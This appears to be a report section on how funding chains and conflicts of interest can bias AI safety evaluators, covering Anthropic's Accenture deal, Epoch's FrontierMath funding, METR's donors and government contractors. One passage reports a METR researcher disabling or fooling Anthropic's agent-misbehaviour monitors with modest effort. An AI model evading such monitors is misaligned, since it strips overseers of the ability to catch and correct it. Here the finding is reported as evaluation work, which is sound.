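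A developer can also pay an evaluator not to investigate. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The supervisor then never has a bad result to hide, and also saves the cost of the work. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had performed 40,000 dubious tests for BSE (mad cow disease). According to Strausz, the main explanation was that the laboratory wanted to cut costs, though producers knew that its testing was sloppy.

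Preventing this takes a larger reward. Suppose a thorough search costs the evaluator $50,000 out of a fixed fee and has a one in four chance of finding the problem. When the evaluator is paid through the fund, the reward for a reported finding would have to rise from $80,000 to $280,000. The extra $200,000 covers the four searches needed, on average, to find the problem.

### How findings weaken on the way up

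Findings can also get lost when nobody pays to suppress them. For example, a tester may write that a model helped with a dangerous task, her manager may change "helped" to "sometimes helped", and an editor at the consulting group may move the sentence to an appendix. If each layer of review independently has a 10% chance of softening a finding, the chance that it survives intact is about 73% after three layers (0.9³) and 59% after five.

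This calculation treats all findings alike, but people at each layer are likely to soften the same ones because they worry about the same developer. Suppose one finding in ten is serious, and each layer softens serious findings with probability 0.55 and the rest with probability 0.05. The average probability of softening is still 0.1. About 78% of all findings now get through all the layers unsoftened, more than before, but only 9% of the serious ones do. Someone who checked that most of the testers' findings had reached the final report could be wrongly reassured.

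The layers may also react to each other. An evaluator that expects the consulting group to tone down its report may tone it down first to avoid an argument, or may word it more strongly to compensate. A later layer that sees the original test results could restore a finding that an earlier one had weakened.

### Reputation and captured certifiers

The kD rule doesn't specify where an evaluator's reward for honesty comes from. In Strausz's model, it comes from future business. Each producer has one item to sell, with a quality between 0 and 1, and buyers learn its quality only after using it. Without certification, every item sells for the average value, 0.5. A certifier can test an item for a fee and announce its true quality, or it can offer a false top grade in return for a bribe. Buyers who catch the certifier lying never trust it again.

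The certifier stays honest if the largest bribe on offer is worth no more to it than the future profits it would lose. Let p be the fee, c the cost of a test, and δ the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. The condition is

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c).

The left side is the value of the bribe to the certifier. On the right, 1 − 2p is the share of producers who would buy an honest certificate, p − c is the profit on each, and the term with δ adds up all future periods.

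If testing is free and the fee is 0.25, an honest certifier earns an average of 0.125 per period. The owner of a worthless item could sell it uncertified for 0.25 or with a false top grade for 1, so he would pay a bribe of up to 0.75. A certifier that receives the full 0.75 gains as much as it would earn in six honest periods, while one that receives only a fifth of it gains as much as in 1.2. An intermediary that reduces how much of a bribe's value reaches the certifier can therefore make honesty much easier to sustain.

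In Strausz's model, honest certification is easier to sustain when the profession is concentrated and well paid. A certifier that handles all the work has more to lose than one that shares it with rivals, so it can stay honest at a lower fee. Still, honesty sometimes requires a fee higher than the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit.

The same reasoning leads Strausz to doubt the part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, that separated auditing from consulting. He argues that the separation could make capture more likely, because it removes income that an auditor would fear losing. Whether other income discourages capture depends on who would stop buying after a scandal. Consulting income from many clients who value a reputation for honesty gives the firm a reason to protect that reputation. Income from the developer under evaluation gives it much less reason, because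 that developer wanted the mild report. Strausz's argument is therefore consistent with the example in which a firm's other sales to the developer raised k.

Buyers in Strausz's model learn an item's quality as soon as they use it, so they can tell if the certifier lied. People who rely on an AI safety report may wait years to find out whether it was right. Even after an accident, they may not know whether the evaluator hid the danger or missed it. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection calls for a more complicated theory. His condition probably overstates how well the prospect of future business would protect an AI evaluation.

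Less detailed reports might reduce the risk of an evaluator being captured. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that revealing less precise information has this effect for certifiers, because it limits the bribes they could collect. A pass that covers a wide range of quality is worth less to the owner of a bad product than a perfect score. But it also gives readers less information, which is a serious drawback if they need to know how dangerous a model is and in what circumstances.

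### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer can get a favorable report without corrupting anyone if it can choose among reports. Bond issuers have long had this option with credit ratings. In a model by Bolton and colleagues, a rating agency studies an investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so the agency earns nothing from a bad rating. Some investors allow for this, but others take published ratings at face value. The agency reports truthfully as long as its fee is smaller than the reputational damage it expects from overrating an investment that might default.

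In this model, two honest rating agencies can do more harm than one. If each agency judges correctly 80% of the time, a single agency gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. With two agencies whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one good rating is 36%, and the issuer can publish that one and drop the other. The second agency adds information, but trusting investors never see it. Agencies that care less about honesty inflate their ratings more when there are more trusting investors, or when a client brings them a lot of business.

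An intermediary can stop a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, or it can do the shopping for the developer. If a fund picks one evaluator and publishes whatever that evaluator finds, the developer can't choose among evaluators or results. But a consulting group that knows which subcontractors are lenient could hire one and deliver a mild result without anyone discussing it.

Bolton and colleagues find that a rating agency has no reason to inflate a rating if the issuer pays before the rating is given. The issuer could still bury a bad rating, so they would also make agencies publish every rating that an issuer pays for. In their model, the two rules together remove both problems. But an agency that already has its money may stop spending on accuracy, and issuers would then have no reason to hire it. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want oversight of the agencies' methods.

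### Norms and unconscious bias

Most of these models assume that evaluators will suppress a finding whenever they profit from doing so. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* partly relaxes this assumption by studying a certifier that cares about both its own revenue and social welfare. The more weight it puts on revenue, the stronger its incentive to mislead. A professional norm can be stricter than this weighing of revenue against welfare. Evaluators who see reporting a serious danger as a duty may never consider what they would gain by staying silent, so k hardly matters for them.

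Norms can also discourage candour. Tirole cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers. He thought that in many cases common sense and even the general interest led supervisors to falsify information so that the people they monitored could get adequate results. Evaluators who share a background with a developer's safety staff may feel a similar loyalty, even without a side payment.

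A reward for reporting also can't correct unconscious bias, because an evaluator who sincerely favours the milder reading sees nothing to report. An intermediary could help in a way that these models don't capture, since a reviewer at a fund who has never met the developer's staff might read the same results less charitably. She would need the results themselves, because the evaluator's summary would already reflect his bias. She could then publish her own reading beside his, so the fund wouldn't have to edit his report.

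## Consulting groups, subcontractors and other commercial intermediaries

A developer can discreetly reward an intermediary through their other business together, and Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator raises this problem. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company, Anthropic announced that it had chosen Accenture, a consulting group that uses Anthropic's products and helps other companies adopt them.

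### Anthropic, Accenture and Faculty

Anthropic pays Accenture for embedded evaluation, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators are to test models and safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Working inside Anthropic, they could also check whether it keeps its safety commitments.

Faculty was a separate British company with about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Marc Warner is still chief executive of Faculty, the evaluating unit. He is now also chief technology officer of Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, Anthropic's AI system. If Faculty's staff and Anthropic disagreed about how to word a serious finding, the dispute might reach Warner,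 who would have to weigh it in both roles.

Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic described the money as building capacity in independent evaluation, while Accenture described it as investment in "AI safety", which could include much besides evaluation. Spread evenly, $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The investment is separate from Accenture's fee for the work at Anthropic, which its press release does not state. The fee would be a better guide to the conflict of interest, because it is what Accenture would lose if Anthropic chose another evaluator.

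Anthropic's reason for paying directly was urgency. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements until pooled or government funding exists. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The urgency argument has some force, since a pooled fund would take time to set up and models would keep coming out in the meantime. But it explains only why Anthropic paid, not why it chose a firm with so much other business at stake. Anthropic was already discussing embedded work that METR would fund itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

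### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

The two companies had announced the other business nine months earlier. Anthropic (2025) described a joint business group, plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, and a deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code, to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. This was Anthropic's largest deployment at the time. The table shows how a severe finding might affect Accenture in each of its roles.

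| Accenture's role | What it does | Possible effect of a severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Tests Anthropic's models for a fee | Anthropic might not renew the work |
| Customer | Gives its developers Claude Code | Its programmers might lose a tool or have to use a weaker version |
| Seller and adviser | Helps clients adopt Claude, including banks, health companies and public bodies | Clients might delay or cancel projects |
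| Co-investor | Funds a Claude centre with Anthropic to design new products | The investment might earn less |

In models of bribery, the developer has to give the evaluator something to obtain a mild report. Accenture, however, would lose money from a severe report on Anthropic even if Anthropic did nothing. If Accenture earned $50 million a year in profit from work involving Claude, and a severe finding reduced that by a tenth, it would lose $5 million a year however the evaluation was funded. Paying Accenture through a pooled fund would therefore leave part of its conflict of interest in place.

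Accenture's sales might also make it more careful. It has about 9,000 clients, and those that adopted Claude on its advice would be angry to learn that it had kept quiet about a known danger. Strausz similarly argues that income from customers who value honesty can keep a certifier honest. The argument is weaker here because the clients may never learn what Faculty's evaluators knew, particularly if the findings are confidential.

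Accenture also does not depend on a single developer. It announced a similar commercial deal with OpenAI a week before the one with Anthropic, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. The evaluation agreement is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture could therefore withstand losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator could. But it might have the same conflict of interest with the next developer it evaluates. A group that sells AI services from competing developers also has a reason to want AI in general to look safe, and competition between those developers does not offset that incentive.

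Critics focused on the overlap between the two deals. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was paying its evaluator while saying the money should come from elsewhere, and that the evaluator also had the largest Claude Code deployment. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with leading developers, a condition Accenture does not meet.

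Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions about the deal, and Accenture referred NPR to the two companies' press releases, which did not address the potential conflict. Accenture's commercial partnership with Anthropic was public, but someone who read only the evaluation announcement would have learned that Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, and not that much of that AI might be Anthropic's.

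Another large consulting group might have had the same problem. According to Channel Dive, Anthropic says that more than a million staff across Accenture, Cognizant, Deloitte and KPMG use Claude, and PwC has also joined Anthropic's partner programme. A developer that wanted a big professional-services firm with no interest in its sales would have few to choose from. Smaller specialists have less of this business, but they have fewer staff and may depend more on each contract.

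### How the terms developed in October

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) gives a general standard for independence, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* summarises as holding no shares in the evaluated company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on whether one considers the whole group, Faculty or an individual partner. Fees that would be trivial to a group with $70 billion in revenue could pay for a large share of Faculty's staff, and a partner who manages the Anthropic account may depend on that account even more. The degree of Accenture's operational dependence is determined by how easily tens of thousands of programmers could switch to another tool.

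Accenture was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, but METR appears to have received fuller access first. By mid-October, six METR employees had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic said its other evaluator partnerships were at an early stage and came with more limited access and publication rights. METR, which took no fee, therefore had stronger rights than Accenture, which Anthropic paid. This may reflect METR's longer record of working with Anthropic, so it isn't evidence that payment weakened Accenture's position.

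Warner told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluation firms new to the company. If that condition applied to Faculty, a finding could pass through managers at Faculty and Accenture, as well as Anthropic, before the public saw it.

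### OpenAI, Epoch AI and the FrontierMath problems

Anthropic named itself as the payer from the start. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, did not initially disclose that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems for testing AI systems that Epoch published in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. OpenAI paid Epoch, Epoch paid the mathematicians, and the public relied on the scores. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, but a safety test could have the same payment chain.

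OpenAI's role became public on December 20, 2024, the day it announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch revised its paper that day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. For the previous six weeks, the paper had not disclosed that one of the companies competing on the test had paid for the test.

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on the online forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known either. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, because an AI system that had been exposed to the answers would get a misleadingly high score. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, wrote on X that six major contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's special access, and that most of them were unsure whether they would have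 taken part had they known.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to the problems until around o3's launch. Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not consistently, and it had not named the company. He accepted that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal.

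The mathematicians' promise of secrecy protected the test, while Epoch's protected OpenAI and kept the mathematicians from learning that a developer would receive the answers they were keeping secret. When an intermediary is party to both kinds of promise, the people at the end of the chain can have less information than anyone else in it.

Keeping a funder's name from the people who write a test has a benefit, because mathematicians who don't know which company is paying can't tilt the problems in its favour. But this benefit lasts only while they are writing, so it can't justify leaving the funder out of the published paper. Epoch could also have kept this benefit by telling contributors that a developer would get the answers, without naming OpenAI, so that they could decide whether to take part.

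Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but about 50 of them, and Epoch withheld those solutions so that it could check OpenAI's results. According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems or solutions. An outsider can't easily verify a verbal agreement, so the withheld solutions were the more useful protection.

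However, the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked were too few to reveal anything but a large advantage. If a model's true score were 25% on both those problems and the 250 whose solutions OpenAI had, the two measured scores could easily differ by up to about 13 percentage points by chance. Training on the answers might go unnoticed if it raised the score by less than that.

Epoch ran its own test of the released version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power for its test, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had misused its access. Epoch did publish a result that its funder would not have welcomed, so the undisclosed payment had not made it defer to OpenAI in every respect.

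### A testing contractor shared by several developers

Epoch wrote its commissioned problems for one developer, but a contractor that works for several can also face conflicts among its clients. Irregular, a security company formerly known as Pattern Labs, tests how well AI systems can hack, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have cited its work in reports on their models. In an autumn 2026 headline, ITPro named Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several statements about cyber incidents had already mentioned the company.

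Those statements need careful reading, because a developer explaining an incident has a reason to blame its contractor. A contractor that disagreed publicly would risk offending a customer and might breach a confidentiality clause. The developer's account could therefore go unchallenged even if both were at fault. This makes an intermediary useful to a developer even if it doesn't soften any findings.

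A contractor in Irregular's position would ordinarily have to tell each developer what went wrong in that developer's tests. Its duty to its other clients is less clear. It might discover a fault in one developer's testing environment after using the same design for two others. If the fault counts as the first developer's confidential information, warning the others could breach the contract. The contractor could quietly repair the other environments, but those developers would not know to check whether their own systems had already caused harm.

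A contract could solve this by letting the contractor tell every affected client about a safety defect without naming the client where it found the defect. That client would lose little, because the others would learn about the contractor's mistake rather than about that client's model.

Organisations attacked during a test have no contract with the developer or the contractor, so they have to rely on one of the two to tell them voluntarily, or on a law that requires it. The developer is likely to have the records of what its system did, while the contractor knows how it built the test, so each may need the other's information to explain the attack. Each could also assume that the other will notify the victim. Their contract should specify which of them must do this, since a victim that isn't told can't repair the damage.

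People who read developers' safety reports also benefit from knowing who the contractor is. Suppose three developers each publish a reassuring result, and each test has a 10% chance of missing a weakness that all three systems share. The chance that all three tests miss it is 0.1% if they fail independently, but could be as high as 10% if one contractor designed them all and the same fault would spoil each one. If the reports don't name the contractor, readers may take them as stronger evidence than they are.

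Developers worry that trade secrets could reach a rival through a shared evaluator. According to Reuters, measures under discussion for embedded evaluators include having the developer's employees watch them work and barring them from working at another developer at the same time. A group as large as Accenture could comply with the second restriction by sending different people to each developer, but a small specialist might have to turn away a client and depend more heavily on those it keeps.

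### Testers hired through platforms

Some payment chains end with individuals who earn an hourly rate or a fee per task for trying to make a model misbehave. Some of them deal directly with the developer. Under Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), for instance, the consultant provides services to Anthropic and so knows who the client is. OpenAI also recruited experts under its own name for a network of testers it launched in 2023, and warned applicants that many projects would involve non-disclosure agreements.

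Developers have also recruited testers through general labour platforms. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic hired 324 American workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, who made nearly 39,000 attempts to get harmful responses from its models. Anthropic designed the study and analysed the results, so the workers supplied attacks rather than judgements about whether a model was safe. A tester in this position has little opportunity to soften a conclusion, but one paid by the task may stop looking for harmful responses once the task is complete.

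Other platforms use code names to hide the client's identity. Scale AI, which agreed to run tests for the US AI Safety Institute, also hires freelancers to train and test models for developers. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale used code names for its projects, but that freelancers could sometimes work out who the client was. The report mostly concerned work to improve chatbots, so it does not show how often platforms withhold clients' names from safety testers.

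A platform can have a tie to a developer that its freelancers don't know about. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale, and the press soon reported that Google, a major customer, planned to take its work elsewhere. Rival developers had reason to worry about what Meta might learn. They could leave, but a member of the public who relies on test results has no contract to cancel and may not know which platform supplied the testers.

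Confidentiality duties can pass down such a chain even when the client's name does not. Some contracts, including one that Reuters saw, let evaluation firms publish a developer's confidential information only with the developer's consent. A firm that accepts this condition and uses a subcontractor needs a similar promise from the subcontractor, or it could be in breach of its own contract if the subcontractor discloses the information. The subcontractor needs the same promise from its workers. Each company may also require secrecy about its own business, such as its rates or client list, so the individual tester can end up with the broadest confidentiality duty while knowing the least about whom it protects.

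If such a tester finds that a model gives dangerous instructions and thinks the public should know, she may have to ask the platform for permission to publish, which asks the contractor, which asks the developer. Any of them could refuse, and she might not learn which one did. She also can't tell whether the developer received her warning. A named contact at the developer would help, but the platform would then have to reveal its client.

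Hiding the developer's name from testers makes conflicts of interest harder to find. A tester who doesn't know that she is testing OpenAI's model can't deliberately favour OpenAI, but she also won't know to report that her husband works there. The platform could ask her to declare her ties to every leading developer before assigning her a project, then keep her off any project that presents a conflict without telling her whose model it involves.

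## Donors and governments as payers

A tester on an anonymous platform project can't refuse a particular developer's money because she doesn't know which developer is paying. METR, which is funded mainly by donations, refuses all money from developers, including gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to METR's *Why donate?* Donors and governments then pay instead of the developer, but they may have their own interests in how the developer fares.

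### METR's donors

METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. By August 2026, donors had committed about $71 million over six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* annualizes this to $142 million, but donors often commit money for several years at once, so METR's yearly budget may be much smaller.

METR's first very large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the conference organisation. The initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and RAND, an American research institute, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's share is more than all the contributions it received in 2024, though it may have received the grant over several years. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard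 Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders. Some of its money comes from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden.

METR relies on many donors to keep its evaluations independent, which works if losing any one of them wouldn't do serious damage. But METR's list of supporters gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether the largest donor provides a tenth of the budget or half. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that covers funding, among other subjects, and has six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Donors may have good reasons for privacy, but a relying party needs to know at least the size of the largest gifts to judge METR's independence.

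Refusing developers' money is expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that METR must compete with developers on pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. As developers' salaries rise, METR needs more money from its donors to do the same work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead favours paying evaluators fairly for their work, as larger and older industries do. Fees have the advantage of growing with the amount of testing, whereas donations may not.

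Donations can also be erratic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The drop may look worse than it was, since a nonprofit can receive several years' funding in one year. But an evaluator that depends on a few large grants has good reason to worry about the next one, even if no donor has ever complained about a finding.

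METR's rule applies only to its own income. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a software engineering benchmark that Epoch built for METR in 2025, alongside model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. An evaluator that takes no money from developers can therefore still use tests from an organisation that developers pay. This route for influence is fairly weak, because METR can inspect a benchmark before using it, but the connection wouldn't appear in METR's donor list.

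### Friends and shared offices

METR disclosed that some of the people directly involved in one evaluation "have close personal relationships with AI company staff", NPR reported. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias" when assigning people.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candour but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would ordinarily have a conflict of interest. The comparison describes METR's position fairly, but applying the accountants' rule would exclude evaluators in a field with so few qualified people.

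METR could get some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by letting staff with close ties run the technical tests while others decide how serious the results are. It could also disclose which developer each tie involves. The disclosure, as NPR quoted it, refers only to "AI company staff". In a report on Anthropic, an evaluator might be kinder if their friend works there and harsher if their friend works at OpenAI.

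### The charge about Anthropic's investors

After Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator in September 2026, critics focused on its donors. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, made a more detailed charge in a post on X that drew nearly five million views.

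Bass's argument starts with Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic and moved the shares into a nonprofit. Bass values the shares at more than $7.7 billion. He claims that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of the network around METR, and that METR therefore can't risk harming Anthropic. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

Some of Bass's charge is well supported. Protos, which did not verify the charge, cites a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so the stake could have been worth up to $7.7 billion. Bass has treated this maximum as the actual figure. Moskovitz confirmed that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and said he gets no personal benefit from them. Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't show the size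 of the stake, because it groups private investments together without naming Anthropic.

The link from Moskovitz to METR is much weaker. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, the organisation that recommends many of its grants. But the list is incomplete, and METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million in 2022 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Money from Moskovitz could also reach METR through a pooled fund. None of this means that Anthropic pays METR, and the 2022 grant is small compared with $71 million in new commitments.

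METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This answers Bass's remark about the payroll but not Sacks's complaint, because it doesn't rule out funding from outside investors. METR has confirmed in its disclosures that some staff have close ties to people at AI companies.

Sacks had his own quarrel with Anthropic. In October 2025, while he was still in the White House, he accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was trying to win favourable rules by frightening people. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings and that the accusation was convenient for some in the White House and for rival companies. This background is a reason to check Sacks's claims carefully, though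 they could still be true.

### How a donor's stake could matter without instructions

Bass suggests that evaluators protect Anthropic because their own income depends on its share price. By a rough calculation, this incentive would usually be weak. Suppose a foundation holds $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and gives away 5% of its assets each year. A severe report that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost the foundation $77 million and reduce its annual grants by about $3.9 million. If the foundation spread the cut evenly across its grantees, an evaluator that received 1% of its grants would lose about $39,000 a year. Even if the shares became worthless, the evaluator would lose only about $3.9 million a year.

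The donor has much more at stake than the evaluator. A foundation that cared only about its assets would drop an evaluator to avoid a $77 million loss. Moskovitz's decision to give his shares away removes the motive of personal gain, but the foundation can still have a conflict of interest, because it may want the shares to hold their value so that it can spend more on good causes.

An evaluator that knows about the donor's stake may soften a finding to avoid punishment, even if the donor never threatened or intended any. A clear statement that grants don't depend on findings might help, particularly if the donor has already renewed a grant after a damaging report.

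Donors also influence the field by choosing which organisations to support. Suppose a foundation's staff believe the world is safer when careful companies such as Anthropic build the most advanced systems. They may see applicants who agree as sensible and those who want to halt development as naive. After several rounds of grants, most of the surviving evaluators might share the foundation's view even though none of them ever changed a finding, so checking for altered reports would not detect the donor's influence.

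*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* applies a similar argument to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The movement made AI safety a priority and so drew its members into AI companies. Some of these companies became very valuable, and without anyone having to plan it, their newly rich employees now give to organisations that evaluate those companies.

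METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees blocks the most direct version of that route, but its wording doesn't mention outside investors or former employees who still own shares. The ban also might not cover a current employee's gift to a pooled fund whose managers independently chose to fund METR. METR could close this gap by asking pooled funds how much of their money came from people with shares in a developer.

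Donors' conflicts of interest matter more when evaluators cannot easily find other donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Good Ventures, mostly through Coefficient Giving, has provided 30 to 40% of tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017. The estimate may be unreliable, because the article gives $336 million as the total for AI safety grants in one place and for grants to all causes in another. Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. The article reports no evidence that his job there has influenced grants.

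Donors could also push an evaluator towards alarm. Many people who fund work on AI risk presumably fear a catastrophe, and an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to interest them. Bass combines the two pressures by arguing that the network exaggerates the danger of AI in general while protecting Anthropic. His theory would be worth little if both alarming and reassuring reports counted as evidence for it. It predicts more clearly that METR should treat Anthropic more kindly than its rivals on similar evidence.

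### What would count as evidence

Outside reviewers could test this prediction by reading METR's evidence without knowing which developer it came from. Suppose METR had records of 100 incidents at Anthropic and 100 at a rival, and the reviewers rated 40 in each group as serious. If METR had rated 38 of the rival's incidents as serious but only 25 of Anthropic's, METR would appear lenient towards Anthropic. A gap that large between METR's two figures would arise by chance about one time in 20.

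Even that result would not show that donors were responsible. METR's staff might have friends at Anthropic, or Anthropic might have given them reassuring details that the reviewers lacked. Comparing METR with an evaluator that had similar friendships but different donors would help separate these explanations. Grant records would also help if donors had repeatedly cut funding after severe reports on a developer they part-owned but not after equally severe reports on other developers.

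The available evidence is thinner. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The report goes to METR's donors, so METR evidently did not think it had to hide an embarrassing finding about Anthropic from them. METR reassured readers that Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The disclosure is evidence against the charge of bias but does not disprove it, because a biased evaluator could still publish some criticism to look credible.

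### Governments whose contractors sell to developers

A government has no shares in Anthropic to protect, but it often hires companies that do business with developers. In February 2025, for example, the US AI Safety Institute selected Scale AI as an outside evaluator. Developers, including Google, were also paying Scale for work used to train and improve the kind of models it would test.

Scale compared the planned tests to college readiness exams, which also illustrates the conflict of interest. A company that writes an entrance exam and sells tutoring can prepare its pupils for questions it knows are coming, or write questions that suit them. Scale could have reduced the risk by separating the people who wrote the tests from those who served developers. When Scale announced the agreement, it described the testers as "independent entities" and did not mention its sales to developers.

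The institute could not easily have checked for favouritism. Scale presented the agreement as a way for governments to avoid the expense of building their own testing facilities, but a government without such facilities can't easily repeat a contractor's tests. The institute might not have seen the scores either, since developers could keep them private.

Meta bought its stake in Scale four months after the selection. If Scale had then tested a Meta model under the agreement, it would have been evaluating a company that owned nearly half of its business. A conflict clause limited to Scale's interests on the day it signed would not have covered this conflict.

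A useful conflict-of-interest clause would require the contractor to report new owners and large new customers throughout the contract, and would let the government move a test to another contractor if a conflict arose. It would also need to cover subcontractors, since a contractor with no developer clients might hire one that had several, and to set a threshold for revenue from developers. A contractor that earned $1 million from a government and $100 million from developers would have little reason to put the government first, even if it had disclosed all of that revenue.

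European governments also pay organisations that work closely with developers. METR has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. The contract covers methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR describes it as a small part of its income but does not set out the contract's conflict-of-interest terms. The UK's AI Security Institute donates to METR and is a partner in its work. The British government department that runs the institute has also used Epoch for consultations, around the same time that Epoch worked for xAI and Anthropic.

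METR's conflict of interest with the AI Office would differ from Scale's with the American institute, because METR sells nothing to developers. But METR might learn which risks the office plans to examine while METR staff are working inside a company the office oversees. It might also discover something at that company that the office would want to know but METR has promised to keep confidential. A contract could address the first problem by requiring separate staff. The second requires METR and the developer to agree, before METR finds anything, on what METR may tell a regulator.

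### Political and diplomatic interests

A government may also want a particular result. According to Scale's announcement, one aim of the international network of government AI safety institutes is to foster AI adoption. A government that hopes AI will grow its economy may not welcome a report that scares businesses away from using AI. Officials who have staked their reputations on a policy may be more sensitive to such a report than officials who only administer the policy.

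Political pressure can work against a developer. When Sacks attacked Anthropic from the White House, an evaluator that depended on government contracts might have expected a severe report on Anthropic to be more welcome than a severe report on a company with better White House relations. The evaluator could then have been too harsh on Anthropic and too lenient with the other company.

Critics have alleged the opposite bias under the previous administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, one of President Biden's technology advisers, brought in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. It also reported that he and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. These ties are weak evidence of favouritism, because Anthropic and the officials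 may have agreed about AI policy anyway. But they show that public funding wouldn't necessarily free evaluators from the same donors' influence.

A change of government can alter what an agency wants from its evaluators. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the task of guarding against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American technology. An evaluator working for an agency with that task might hesitate to publish a finding that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

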